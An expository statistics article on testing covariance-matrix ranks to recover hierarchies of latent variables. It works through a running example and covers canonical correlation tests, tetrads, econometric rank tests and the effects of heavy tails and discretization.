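# Rank tests and error propagation when recovering hierarchies of hidden variables from finite data

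## How a hierarchy of hidden variables is read from covariances

Researchers in causal discovery, a branch of statistics, try to work out which variables influence which others from data collected without an experiment. Often the variables of most interest are missing from the data. Psychologists cannot record anxiety or impulsiveness directly, so they record answers to survey questions and treat the answers as effects of the trait. An unmeasured variable that influences the measured ones is called a latent variable. Latent variables may themselves have latent causes, as when one broad disposition shapes several narrower traits and each trait shapes several answers. This structure is a latent hierarchy, a causal graph whose leaves are the measured variables and in which a latent variable can have children that are all latent.

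A family of algorithms reconstructs such hierarchies from the measured variables alone, working upward one layer at a time. They rely on the fact that when a few latent variables account for all the dependence between two groups of measured variables, the matrix of covariances between the groups has less than full rank.

### Covariance and rank

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. If both have variance 1, it equals their correlation. The cross-covariance matrix of two groups of variables contains the covariance of each variable in one group with each variable in the other. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with rows (0.40, 0.32) and (0.30, 0.24) has rank 1, because the second row is three quarters of the first. If the last entry were 0.30 instead,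 the rank would be 2.

That rank-1 matrix comes from the simplest latent variable model, in which one latent variable L with variance 1 influences four measured variables, Y1 to Y4. Each measured variable equals a coefficient times L plus its own independent noise, so the covariance of any two is the product of their coefficients. With coefficients 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the covariances of Y1 and Y2 with Y3 and Y4 are the four numbers above. The rows are proportional whatever the coefficients are, because Y1 and Y2 have only L in common with Y3 and Y4. A matrix with lower rank than its size allows is called rank deficient.

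*Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu et al., 2025) traces this four-variable structure to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1914 and uses it to show why rank is worth testing. For all three ways of splitting the four variables into two pairs, the covariance matrix between the pairs has rank 1. But no two of the variables are independent, even after conditioning on the others, so a method that tests only for conditional independence cannot distinguish this model from one in which the four influence each other directly. The ranks rule out the second model, which would give rank 1 for all three splits only by coincidence.

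### The model and a running example

Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, extended the idea to many layers. In their linear latent hierarchical model, every variable is a weighted sum of its latent parents plus noise, and all noise terms are independent:

X_i = Σ_j b_ij L_j + ε_i for the measured variables, and L_j = Σ_k c_jk L_k + ε_j for the latent ones.

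A variable may have several parents, and more than one path may connect two variables, so the graph need not be a tree.

A tree is enough to follow the reasoning, however. Take two upper latent variables, R1 and R2, where R1 causes R2. Below them sit six lower latent variables, each with three measured children:

```
R1 ─┬─ L1 ── X1   X2   X3
    ├─ L2 ── X4   X5   X6
    ├─ L3 ── X7   X8   X9
    └─ R2 ─┬─ L4 ── X10  X11  X12
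           ├─ L5 ── X13  X14  X15
           └─ L6 ── X16  X17  X18
```

Every variable has variance 1 and every edge has correlation 0.5, so X1, for example, equals 0.5 times L1 plus noise of variance 0.75. The correlation between two measured variables follows from a rule of path analysis, which *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) restates in modern form. Each route that goes up from one variable to a common source and down to the other contributes the product of the coefficients along it and the variance of the source, and the correlation is the sum of these contributions. In this tree each pair has a single route, which leaves three possible values.

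| Pair | Route | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster (X1, X2) | X1 – L1 – X2 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Different clusters, same branch (X1, X4) | X1 – L1 – R1 – L2 – X4 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |
| Different branches (X1, X10) | X1 – L1 – R1 – R2 – L4 – X10 | 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 |

A cluster is a set of variables that an algorithm places under the same latent parent or parents. In this example, the correct clusters at the bottom are the six groups of three. No edge is weak, so the small correlations in the lower rows come only from the number of edges between the variables.

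### The rank theorem

A set of latent variables separates two measured groups if holding the set fixed leaves no route along which the groups could still depend on each other. For two groups A and B, both larger than the rank in question, the theorem in the form that Huang and colleagues use is

rank Σ(A, B) = min { |S| : S is a set of latent variables that separates A from B },

where Σ(A, B) is the cross-covariance matrix and |S| is the number of variables in S. In words, the rank equals the smallest number of latent variables that separates the groups.

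If S separates A from B in a linear model, then Σ(A, B) = Σ(A, S) Σ(S, S)⁻¹ Σ(S, B). The rank of Σ(A, B) is therefore at most |S|, because the middle factor has only |S| rows and columns and a product of matrices cannot have higher rank than any of its factors. The rank is also generally no lower than the size of the smallest separating set, which Sullivant and colleagues prove for a wider class of graphs by expanding determinants as sums over routes. If the smallest separating set has k variables, then k routes run between A and B without meeting, and these routes contribute a term to the determinant that no other term in the formula cancels. Particular coefficients can still make the determinant zero, so the rank equals k for almost all coefficients.

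In the running example, the covariances of {X1, X2} with {X3, X4} form a matrix with two identical rows, (0.25, 0.0625). Its rank is 1 because L1 alone separates the two pairs. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, the rows are (0.25, 0.0625) and (0.0625, 0.25), so the determinant is 0.0586 and the rank is 2. L1 connects X1 to X2 and L2 connects X4 to X5, and no single variable blocks both paths.

A rank gives the number of separating variables but not their place in the graph. The matrix between {X1, X2} and {X4, X5} also has rank 1, which L1, R1 or L2 could each explain. The matrix between the whole upper branch, X1 to X9, and X10 to X18 has rank 1 too. An algorithm therefore has to combine many ranks, starting with the smallest rank-deficient groups. Otherwise it would put all nine variables of a branch under one parent.

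The linearity assumption can be partly relaxed. Spirtes (2013) proved in *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* that the rank limit also holds when latent variables influence each other nonlinearly or in feedback loops, as long as the steps from the separating variables to the measured ones are linear and contain no loops.

### Building upward from the measured layer

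The procedure of Huang and colleagues starts with the measured variables as its active set. It tests small groups from this set against all the other active variables, first for covariance matrices of rank 1. When it finds rank-deficient groups, it merges those that overlap into a cluster and gives the cluster as many latent parents as the rank. The parents replace their children in the active set, and the tests repeat. If no group is deficient, the procedure tests for the next higher rank. When it finds no more clusters, it links the remaining variables, and two further passes correct wrong groupings and edges. Since latent variables have no recorded values, later tests use their measured descendants instead.

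These stand-ins, called surrogates, work because of pure children. The pure children of a set of latent variables are the variables whose only parents are those latent variables. For example, X1, X2 and X3 are pure children of L1, and L1, L2, L3 and R2 are pure children of R1. Following pure children down to the bottom layer gives a latent variable's measured pure descendants. Huang and colleagues prove that replacing the latent variables with these descendants leaves the rank unchanged.

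In the running example, the first round finds the six clusters of three and adds the latent variables L1 through L6. The second round tests, among others, {L1, L2} against {L3, L4}. If these latent variables were observed, both rows of the matrix would be (0.25, 0.125). With X1, X4, X7 and X10 as surrogates, both rows are (0.0625, 0.03125), so the matrix still has rank 1, but its entries are a quarter of the size. The round ends with L1 through L3 under one parent and L4 through L6 under another, and the procedure joins the two parents.

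### What the asymptotic theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that this procedure asymptotically identifies the latent variables and the graph that connects them, up to some ambiguities that no rank can resolve. The proof requires assumptions about both the graph and the coefficients.

A set of k latent variables that share children needs at least k + 1 pure children and another k + 1 neighbours. These numbers follow from the theorem, because a matrix can have a deficient rank of k only if it has at least k + 1 rows and k + 1 columns. In the example k is 1, and L1 meets the condition with X1 and X2 as pure children and X3 and R1 as neighbours. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small graph whose latent variable has too few children and neighbours. A graph with no latent variable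 produces the same ranks, so no amount of data could distinguish the two. The requirement is sufficient but not strictly necessary, and Huang and colleagues note in their appendix that some sets with only k further neighbours remain identifiable. Further conditions restrict how sets of latent variables may overlap and require extra neighbours for working out the edges between them.

The assumption about coefficients, called rank faithfulness, is that every rank deficiency in the data comes from the graph and not from a coincidence in their values. Spirtes defends it by arguing that the coefficients that violate it have measure zero, so a random draw from any continuous distribution would almost never produce them. He adds that the algorithms may still be impractical, because a determinant can be nonzero but very close to zero, and an algorithm that relies on tests could then be wrong with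 high probability unless the sample were unrealistically large.

In the running example, let a1, a2, a4 and a5 be the coefficients on the edges to X1, X2, X4 and X5, and let ρ be the correlation between L1 and L2. The determinant for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} is then a1·a2·a4·a5·(1 − ρ²). It is zero only if a coefficient is zero or the two latent variables are perfectly correlated. But it is close to zero whenever the coefficients are small or the latent variables are almost perfectly correlated, and neither is unusual. One layer up, the matrix for {X1, X10} against {X4, X13} shows that L1 and L4 belong under different parents. Its determinant is 0.0029, which satisfies rank faithfulness but would be easy to mistake for zero. However, Spirtes counts simulations and real applications as evidence that an earlier algorithm of this type, BuildPureClusters, works at reasonable sample sizes.

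When all the assumptions hold, the output is a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs with the same variables, the same connections and the same places where two unconnected causes meet in a common effect. In the running example, the method can recover the link between R1 and R2 but not its direction. The output may also include edges from latent variables to children they do not influence, if those edges leave every rank unchanged. The latent variables are also unnamed. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, a 2026 paper that applies rank-based discovery to questionnaires, a discovered latent variable can be identified only through the items it reaches.

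The theorem's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the output is correct in the limit of unlimited data. The theorem gives no sample size, no rate at which errors become rarer and no bound on the chance of a wrong graph from, say, 5,000 observations. In simulations with mostly strong coefficients, Huang and colleagues recovered on average 70% of the clusters in the measured layer of general hierarchies from 2,000 observations and 86% from 10,000. Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024), two of whom also co-wrote the 2022 paper, write in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* that methods built on successive tests may be unreliable in practice despite their asymptotic consistency, especially with many variables. They attribute this to the order of testing, the propagation of errors and the difficulty of choosing a significance level.

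### The two errors and their direction

Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* that with unlimited data, the sample covariances would equal the true ones and the rank could be calculated directly. In a finite sample, noise destroys the exact proportion between rows, so the estimated matrix almost always has full rank, whatever the true rank. The algorithm therefore needs a statistical test, usually one based on canonical correlations (the successive largest correlations between linear combinations of the two groups). The null hypothesis is that the rank is at most r, and the test rejects it only when the data provide clear evidence against it.

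The null hypothesis is thus low rank. The algorithm adds a latent variable when the test fails to reject it, and a rejection means that the group is not a cluster. In most scientific testing, by contrast, the null hypothesis is that nothing is there, and wrongly rejecting it produces a false discovery.

A false deficiency occurs when a full-rank matrix is judged deficient, and it creates a latent variable or cluster that does not exist. It happens when the test has too little power, meaning too small a chance of detecting that the rank exceeds r. For example, with 200 observations, a sample correlation between unrelated variables has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than any of the four true entries in the {X1, X10} against {X4, X13} matrix. A test on this matrix will usually fail to reject rank 1, and an algorithm that then treats the rank as 1 will put L1 and L4 under the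 same parent.

The opposite mistake is a missed deficiency, where the algorithm judges a deficient matrix full-rank and overlooks all or part of a real cluster. This wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, an error whose rate the significance level is meant to fix. At a constant level of 5%, more data does not make the error rarer. For every test to be right in the limit, the analyst has to lower the level as the sample grows, but slowly enough that power still rises.

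The first round of the running example tests 153 pairs of measured variables, each against the remaining 16. Eighteen of the pairs lie within a true cluster, and a well-calibrated test at the 5% level will wrongly reject about one of them on average. The other 135 pairs straddle two clusters. Any of these could produce a false deficiency, and the significance level does not limit the rate of that error.

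## Testing the rank of a covariance submatrix

An algorithm that works from a finite sample must test whether the part of a cross-covariance matrix beyond rank r is larger than noise alone would produce. The sample determinant is not enough to decide this, because its size also depends on the units of the variables and on the strength of whatever the two groups of variables share. The standard test first rescales both groups to remove the effect of units. It then splits the dependence between them into separate correlations, from strongest to weakest, and checks whether those after the r-th could all be zero.

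### From covariances to canonical correlations

Let one group contain p variables and the other q. Write Σxx and Σyy for the covariance matrices within the groups and Σxy for the cross-covariance matrix. The first step, whitening, multiplies each group by the inverse square root of its own covariance matrix. Every variable in a whitened group has variance 1 and no correlation with the others in that group. The cross-covariance matrix of the whitened groups is

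K = Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2).

K has the same rank as Σxy, since the matrices on either side of Σxy are invertible.

The second step is a singular value decomposition, which factors K into a rotation of one group of variables, a diagonal matrix and a rotation of the other group. The diagonal entries are the singular values of K, which equal the min(p, q) canonical correlations ρ1 ≥ ρ2 ≥ …, all between 0 and 1. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) traces the technique of canonical correlation analysis to Harold Hotelling in 1936. After the rotations, each new variable correlates only with its partner in the other group, so the number of nonzero canonical correlations is the rank.

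For three matrices from the running example, the true values are as follows.

| Groups | Rank | ρ1 | ρ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} | 1 | 0.322 | 0 |
| {X1, X4} and {X2, X5} | 2 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| {X1, X10} and {X4, X13} | 2 | 0.091 | 0.032 |

The determinants of the last two matrices differ by a factor of 20, but their second canonical correlations differ by a factor of only 6. The determinant also shrinks when ρ1 is small, although ρ1 does not affect whether the rank exceeds 1.

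With real data, the analyst puts sample covariances into the same formula to get the sample canonical correlations ρ̂1, ρ̂2 and so on. Because of noise, these are above zero even when the true values are zero.

### The test statistic

The null hypothesis that the rank is at most r means that every canonical correlation after the r-th is zero. The test statistic is

−(N − (p + q + 3)/2) Σ log(1 − ρ̂i²), with the sum running from i = r + 1 to min(p, q),

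where N is the number of observations and log is the natural logarithm. If the data are Gaussian and the rank is exactly r, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the one observed. The test rejects rank r when the p-value falls below the chosen significance level.

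The logarithm comes from a comparison of likelihoods. *On Reduction of Dimensionality under Multivariate Regression and Canonical Correlation Models* (Krishnaiah, 1986) credits the procedure to M. S. Bartlett in 1947 and reports a 1974 proof by Yasunori Fujikoshi that it is the likelihood ratio test. This test compares the highest likelihood attainable by a model of rank r with the highest attainable by a model of any rank. For a single pair of Gaussian variables with sample correlation ρ̂, forcing the correlation to zero multiplies the highest attainable likelihood by (1 − ρ̂²)^(N/2). The canonical pairs are uncorrelated with one another, so their factors multiply. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives −N Σ log(1 − ρ̂i²), which is close to N times the sum of the squared correlations when the correlations are small.

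The degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints that the null hypothesis imposes. A p by q matrix has pq free parameters, but one of rank r has only r(p + q − r). The difference is (p − r)(q − r).

Without the correction, the multiplier would be N. *Model-Free Inference for Characterizing Protein Mutations through a Coevolutionary Lens* (2026) uses that form with r = 0 to test whether two positions in a protein depend on each other. But canonical correlation analysis uses the weights that maximise the correlations in the sample, so in small samples the uncorrected statistic tends to be too large for the chi-square distribution. Subtracting (p + q + 3)/2 from N brings the statistic's average closer to that distribution's mean. The correction lowers the statistic by 0.7% for two groups of two variables with 500 observations, and by about 5% for a pair against 16 other variables with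 200 observations.

The correction is approximate. Nielsen (1999), in *The likelihood ratio test for rank in bivariate canonical correlation analysis*, studied the test of whether the smaller of two canonical correlations is zero. In simulations, scaling the statistic by its exact average improved the fit to the limiting distribution, but the usual expansion approximated that average poorly. According to SAS Institute's *The CANCORR Procedure* (1999), the manual for one widely used program, the program uses an F distribution instead of the chi-square because the F is more accurate in small samples. The manual adds that at least one of the two groups of variables should be approximately Gaussian for the p-values to be valid.

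### A borderline decision

Suppose that an algorithm tests rank 1 for two groups of two variables with 500 observations, and that the second sample canonical correlation is 0.10. Only one term enters the sum:

−(500 − 3.5) × log(1 − 0.01) = 496.5 × 0.01005 ≈ 4.99.

With one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0255. At the 5% level, where the critical value is 3.84, the test rejects rank 1 and the algorithm gives the variables of the first pair no shared parent. At the 1% level, where the critical value is 6.63, the test accepts rank 1 and the pair gets a shared parent. The same data lead to two different graphs, and they don't determine which level is right. The p-value means only that a matrix of true rank 1 would produce a second correlation at least this large in about one of every 40 samples.

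It can help to turn the significance level into the smallest second correlation that leads to rejection. For two groups of two variables these thresholds are:

| Significance level | N = 500 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| 1% | 0.115 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.147 | 0.047 |

A lower level raises the threshold. It makes missed deficiencies rarer and false deficiencies more common.

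The threshold also depends on the size of the groups. In the first round of the running example, the algorithm tests each pair against the 16 other measured variables. The sum still has only one term, but the test now has 15 degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% threshold at 500 observations from 0.088 to 0.223. With 16 variables to weight, the analysis finds much larger correlations by chance.

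### Which printed formula tests the hypothesis

The papers on latent hierarchies use several versions of this statistic. The table shows each one applied to the borderline case, with the added assumption that the first sample canonical correlation is 0.30.

| Version | Sum over i | Degrees of freedom | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, preprint | 1 to max(p, q) | (p − r)(q − r) = 1 | 51.8 | below 10⁻¹² |
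| Huang and colleagues, conference proceedings | r + 1 to max(p, q) | (p − r)(q − r) = 1 | 4.99 | 0.0255 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | r + 1 to max(p, q) | (p − r)(q − r) = 1 | 4.99 | 0.0255 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2025 | r + 1 to min(p, q) | (p − r + 1)(q − r + 1) = 4 | 4.99 | 0.29 |

The proceedings version and the 2023 version test the stated hypothesis. Their upper limit of max(p, q) does no harm, because there are no correlations beyond min(p, q) and a program that sets the extra terms to zero adds nothing to the sum. Krishnaiah's review also starts the sum after the r-th correlation.

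The preprint's sum starts at the first canonical correlation, which can be arbitrarily large under the null hypothesis. The covariance submatrix between {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} has rank 1 and a first canonical correlation of 0.322, so this sum would give a statistic of about 54 at 500 observations. The test would then reject almost every real cluster, and more data would make the problem worse. This is almost certainly a misprint. Starting the sum at 1 is correct only for r = 0, when the null hypothesis is that the groups are uncorrelated.

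The algorithm in the 2023 paper, RLCD (Rank-based Latent Causal Discovery), is another reason to start the sum after the r-th correlation. RLCD also allows measured variables to influence one another, and it uses rank tests in place of conditional independence tests. To check whether a set C separates A from B, it adds C to both groups and tests whether the rank equals the number of variables in C. Any variable correlates perfectly with itself, so the first canonical correlations, one for each variable in C, all equal 1. The sum has to skip them because log(1 − 1) is undefined. When A and B are single variables, the remaining correlation is the ordinary partial correlation between them.

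The 2025 paper's degrees of freedom seem to reflect a difference in indexing. Its expression is correct if the index refers to the first correlation being tested, as in the University of Toronto course notes *Tutorial 10*, rather than to the number of correlations the null hypothesis leaves free. But it gives too many degrees of freedom for the paper's own hypothesis, that the rank is at most k. In the borderline case, the test would then accept rank 1 at every conventional level.

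Software may be correct even when a printed formula is wrong. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* uses the version of RLCD released in causal-learn, a Python library, with a faster implementation of the rank test that runs on a graphics processor. The two implementations made the same decision in all 1,000 test cases. This is evidence that they agree with each other, but it doesn't establish that either is well calibrated.

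### Choosing a rank, and a level that shrinks

To estimate the rank, the analyst tests r = 0, then r = 1, and so on, stopping at the first value that the test does not reject. If the test rejects every value below min(p, q), the matrix is estimated to have full rank. With sample correlations of 0.30 and 0.10 and 500 observations, the statistic for r = 0 is 51.8 with four degrees of freedom, far above the 5% critical value of 9.49. The statistic for r = 1 is 4.99, as in the borderline case. The estimated rank is therefore 2 at the 5% level and 1 at the 1% level.

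Running several tests in sequence does not increase the chance of overestimating the rank. The sequence overestimates the rank only if it reaches the true rank and the test there wrongly rejects it, which happens with probability at most about α, the significance level. It underestimates the rank if a test at some lower rank fails to reject, which becomes increasingly unlikely as the sample grows. At a fixed level of 5%, the estimate is therefore right about 95% of the time in the large-sample limit, unless the matrix has full rank. In that case the rank cannot be overestimated, so the probability of a correct estimate approaches 1.

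In general, the level has to shrink as N grows, but not too fast. The critical value rises as the level falls. It has to grow without bound, but more slowly than N, because the statistic grows in proportion to N when the true rank exceeds r. A level of α = 1/N satisfies both conditions. With one degree of freedom, its critical value rises from 9.5 at 500 observations to 18.2 at 50,000, while the typical statistic for a fixed nonzero correlation grows a hundredfold. A level of e^(−N) falls too fast. Its critical value is about 2N, so the test would not detect a second canonical correlation below roughly 0.93, however large the sample.

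Krishnaiah describes an equivalent approach, which chooses the rank k that minimizes half the uncorrected statistic plus k times a penalty C. The penalty acts as half a critical value. Bai, Krishnaiah and Zhao proved in 1986 that the chosen rank is eventually correct with probability one if C grows more slowly than N but faster than log log N, as log N does. They extended the result to non-Gaussian data under further conditions. Robin and Smith, whose test appears below, also give a sequential procedure that finds the right rank in the limit. *On Estimating the Dimensionality in Canonical Correlation Analysis* introduces an estimator based on a marginal likelihood but shows that it does not converge to the true rank without a modification.

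These conditions barely narrow the choice of level for a given dataset. Levels of 1/N and 100/N both satisfy them, but at 2,000 observations the first is 0.05% and the second is 5%, and tests at these levels will often give different results. The analyst has to choose based on which error would do more harm in the particular graph.

In RLCD, the effect of the significance level is harder to predict. When the algorithm finds a rank-deficient group, it checks smaller subsets of that group and discards the group if any subset is also deficient, to avoid mistaking a common effect for a sign of a common cause. In the simplest case, a pair fails this check if either variable on its own appears uncorrelated with the remaining variables. A lower significance level makes the main test accept more groups but also makes the check discard more of them, so the number of clusters could rise or fall.

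### Tetrads

For two groups of two variables, rank 1 means that the determinant is zero. With variables 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other, the determinant is the tetrad difference

τ = σ13σ24 − σ14σ23,

where σ13 is the covariance of variables 1 and 3. In 1928 the statistician John Wishart derived a sampling variance for τ in Gaussian data:

[ D12 D34 (N + 1)/(N − 1) − D ] / (N − 2).

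Here D12 and D34 are the determinants of the covariance matrices within each pair, and D is the determinant of the covariance matrix of all four variables. Dividing τ by the square root of this variance gives a statistic to compare with the standard normal distribution.

Since τ² equals D12 D34 ρ1² ρ2², the squared statistic in Wishart's test is approximately Nρ2² when N is large and ρ2 is much smaller than ρ1, as in the canonical correlation test. The two tests differ when ρ2 is a sizeable fraction of ρ1. In the borderline case, with sample correlations of 0.30 and 0.10, Wishart's test gives a p-value of about 0.037 and the canonical correlation test gives 0.0255, so both reject at 5% but not at 1%.

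Kenneth Bollen proposed a distribution-free version in 1990. It does not require Gaussian variables because it estimates the variance of τ from the fourth moments of the data (averages of products of four deviations). Fourth moments are noisy because a few extreme observations can dominate them, so the test needs larger samples to be reliable.

Tetrads suit algorithms that look only for single latent parents. Huang and colleagues note that two earlier methods of this kind, by Silva and colleagues in 2006 and by Kummerfeld and Ramsey in 2016, require three measured children for each latent variable. Tetrads become awkward with more than four variables because the analyst has to combine many dependent tests. For example, testing a pair of variables against 16 others involves 120 tetrads, all of which must vanish for the rank to be 1. The canonical correlation test covers them all with a single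 statistic and 15 degrees of freedom. It also extends directly to rank 2 and above, where the corresponding determinants have three or more rows.

### Rank tests from econometrics

Econometricians test the rank of regression coefficient matrices, which have the same rank as the cross-covariance matrix between the predictors and the outcomes. Many of their tests are useful here because they do not rely on Gaussian data. *A Unifying Theory of Tests of Rank* (Al-Sadoon, 2017) shows that most of these tests share one structure. The analyst approximates the estimated matrix by one of rank r, finds the weighted combinations of the approximation's rows and columns that equal zero, and applies the same weights to the original estimate. If the true rank is r, the result is only noise, and the test measures its size relative to its estimated covariance. Tests that scale an estimate by its own covariance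 in this way are called Wald tests.

The tests differ mainly in what they assume about that covariance. Anderson's canonical correlation test of 1951 requires a Kronecker structure, in which the covariance of the matrix entries is the product of one part for the rows and one for the columns. This holds in a regression whose errors have the same spread at every value of the predictors. Kleibergen and Paap, in *Generalized Reduced Rank Tests using the Singular Value Decomposition*, drop this requirement and still obtain a standard chi-square limit. Unlike some earlier alternatives, their statistic does not depend on the order of the variables.

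*Tests of Rank* (Robin and Smith, 2000) relaxes a different assumption by allowing the covariance matrix of the estimates to be singular with unknown rank. But the test statistic's limiting distribution is that of a weighted sum of chi-square variables, and the analyst has to estimate the weights from the data.

A more general test requires more estimates. For a pair against 16 variables, the cross-covariance matrix has 32 entries, and a fully general covariance matrix for those entries has 528 distinct elements. With a few hundred observations, these estimates would be poor. Assuming a Kronecker structure requires only the two covariance matrices already used for whitening. Al-Sadoon found no best test in either theory or simulations, and he advises researchers to choose on other grounds, such as the amount of computation. For algorithms that repeat a test thousands of times on resampled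 data, he recommends statistics based on matrix decompositions that take less computation.

For latent hierarchies, the canonical correlation test is a sensible default when the variables are continuous and roughly Gaussian. A robust Wald test is worth using instead when the sample is large, the groups are small and the Gaussian assumption is doubtful.

### Singular-value thresholds

The simplest approach is to count the singular values above a fixed cutoff. This requires no distribution theory, so it works even for matrices whose sampling behaviour is unknown. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (2025) uses singular values to estimate the ranks of such matrices, which contain higher-order cumulants (summaries of the data beyond variances and covariances) instead of covariances. In the paper's experiments, the method also allows at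 most two latent variables behind any two measured ones, to guarantee that the search for further latent variables ends.

A cutoff has no stated error rate, and the same cutoff can be reasonable for one matrix and useless for another. With 500 observations and a cutoff of 0.10 on the second canonical correlation, noise alone exceeds the cutoff in about 2.5% of samples for two groups of two variables whose true rank is 1. For a pair against 16 variables, also of true rank 1, noise exceeds it in more than 99% of samples, so an algorithm with this cutoff would miss nearly every real cluster in the first round of the running example. Without whitening, the results would also change with the units of measurement. To give the right rank in the limit, a cutoff must shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the noise, which falls in proportion to 1/√N. Choosing a good cutoff therefore requires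 much the same knowledge of the noise as a formal test.

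## When the stated error rate of a rank test is wrong

A rank test at the 5% level has an error rate of 5% only if its statistic follows the chi-square distribution when the null hypothesis is true. The derivation of that distribution assumes independent observations of jointly Gaussian variables, a true rank equal to the rank tested, and far more observations than variables. Real data often violate one of these assumptions, and the actual rate can then be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. A rate above 5% makes the test miss more deficiencies, while a rate below 5% makes it report more false ones, as a stricter significance level would.

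### Heavy tails

Let u and v be canonical variables after the r-th, one from each group. If the rank is r, their true correlation is zero. Both have variance 1, so their sample covariance has variance E(u²v²)/N, where E is the population average. The chi-square distribution requires E(u²v²) = 1, which holds if u and v are independent. If extreme values of u and v tend to occur in the same observations, whatever their signs, E(u²v²) exceeds 1 and the sample correlations vary more than the test allows for.

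The effect is simplest in elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian and the multivariate t distribution, where a random factor rescales all the variables of an observation together. In this family, E(u²v²) = 1 + κ, where κ is a third of each variable's excess kurtosis (the average fourth power of the standardized variable, minus 3). Muirhead and Waternaux (1980), in *Asymptotic Distributions in Canonical Correlation-Analysis and Other Multivariate Procedures for Non-Normal Populations*, showed that tests on canonical correlations are sensitive to such departures from the Gaussian. For elliptical distributions, the test statistic approximately follows 1 + κ times the usual chi-square distribution, so dividing it by an estimate of 1 + κ corrects the test. The table gives the actual large-sample rejection rates of an uncorrected test at the 5% level.

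| 1 + κ | Example | Two groups of two, rank 1 | Pair against 16 variables, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Lightest elliptical tails possible with 18 variables | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | Gaussian | 5% | 5% |
| 1.33 | t with 10 degrees of freedom | 9% | 23% |
| 1.67 | t with 7 degrees of freedom | 13% | 45% |
| 2.2 | National running records | 19% | 73% |

*A Procedure for Assessing Vector Correlations* (Allaire and Lepage, 1992) estimates κ at about 1.2 for the men's records of 55 countries in eight running events, and the last row uses this estimate. The error grows with the size of the groups because the chi-square distribution becomes narrower relative to its mean, so scaling it by the same factor moves more of it past the critical value.

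Outside the elliptical family, a single factor is not enough. *On some tests of the covariance matrix under general conditions* (Gupta and Xu, 2006) restates the general result that the statistic tends to a weighted sum of independent chi-square variables, each with one degree of freedom, with weights that depend on fourth moments. Skewness does not affect this limit. *A New Test for High-Dimensional Elliptical Distributions* (2026) gives a way to check whether one factor is enough, using the fact that all variables in an elliptical distribution have the same kurtosis.

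In the four-variable latent hierarchy with coefficients 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the second canonical variable of the first pair must be uncorrelated with Y3 and Y4, so it is proportional to Y1/0.8 − Y2/0.6. The latent variable cancels in this difference, leaving only the noise of Y1 and Y2. The second canonical variable of the other pair likewise contains only the noise of Y3 and Y4. If the noise terms are independent, so are these two variables, and E(u²v²) = 1 whatever the shape of the noise. By the general result, the standard test is then correct in large samples even if every variable is far from Gaussian.

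The stated error rate is wrong when the variables share a scale that varies between observations, as when some survey respondents choose extreme answers to every question. This problem is hard to detect from the canonical correlations. In the simulations in *Bias and Precision of the Squared Canonical Correlation Coefficient* (Leach and Henson, 2014), non-Gaussian data barely changed the bias of the squared correlations, which was large either way. In a calibration check, heavy tails of this kind produce too many p-values near zero. The average simulated statistic divided by its degrees of freedom estimates the factor 1 + κ.

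### Variables recorded in categories

Survey questions usually offer a few ordered answers, even when the attitude behind them is continuous. Many analysts treat the answer codes 1, 2 and 3 as numbers, which can change the rank of the true matrix.

Suppose four yes-or-no questions share one latent variable, and the underlying attitudes are Gaussian with correlation 0.5 between any two. The test compares two pairs of questions. In each pair, 16% of respondents answer yes to one question and 84% to the other. Two questions with the same share of yes answers have a correlation of 0.28, and two with different shares have one of 0.16. The cross-covariance matrix of the answers has rank 2, with a second canonical correlation of 0.14, although the matrix of the attitudes has rank 1. With 500 observations the 5% threshold is 0.088, so the test will usually miss this cluster, and more data makes this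 mistake more likely.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which discretization turns a matrix of rank 1 into one of rank 3, even with unlimited data. They also point out that the numbers used to code answers are arbitrary, since 1, 2 and 2.1 would preserve the order of three answers just as well.

Alternatively, one can estimate the correlations between the underlying variables. If these variables are Gaussian, the share of each answer gives the cut points between categories, and the correlation is then estimated by maximum likelihood from how often each combination of answers occurs. These estimates converge to the right matrix, but they are noisier than correlations from continuous data. For two independent variables, each split at its median, the variance of the estimate is π²/4, or about 2.5, times as large. A 5% test of zero correlation that uses the variance for continuous data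 would therefore reject about 21% of the time.

The permutation test that Dong and colleagues propose obtains its reference distribution from the data instead:

1. Estimate the correlations of all the variables by maximum likelihood, one pair at a time but in a form that guarantees a valid correlation matrix.
2. Calculate the canonical weights and the usual statistic for rank k.
3. Shuffle the observations of one group, so that each is matched with a random observation of the other, and estimate the correlations between the groups again.
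4. Apply the original weights to the new correlations, drop the first k canonical variables of each group, and calculate the statistic from the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one.

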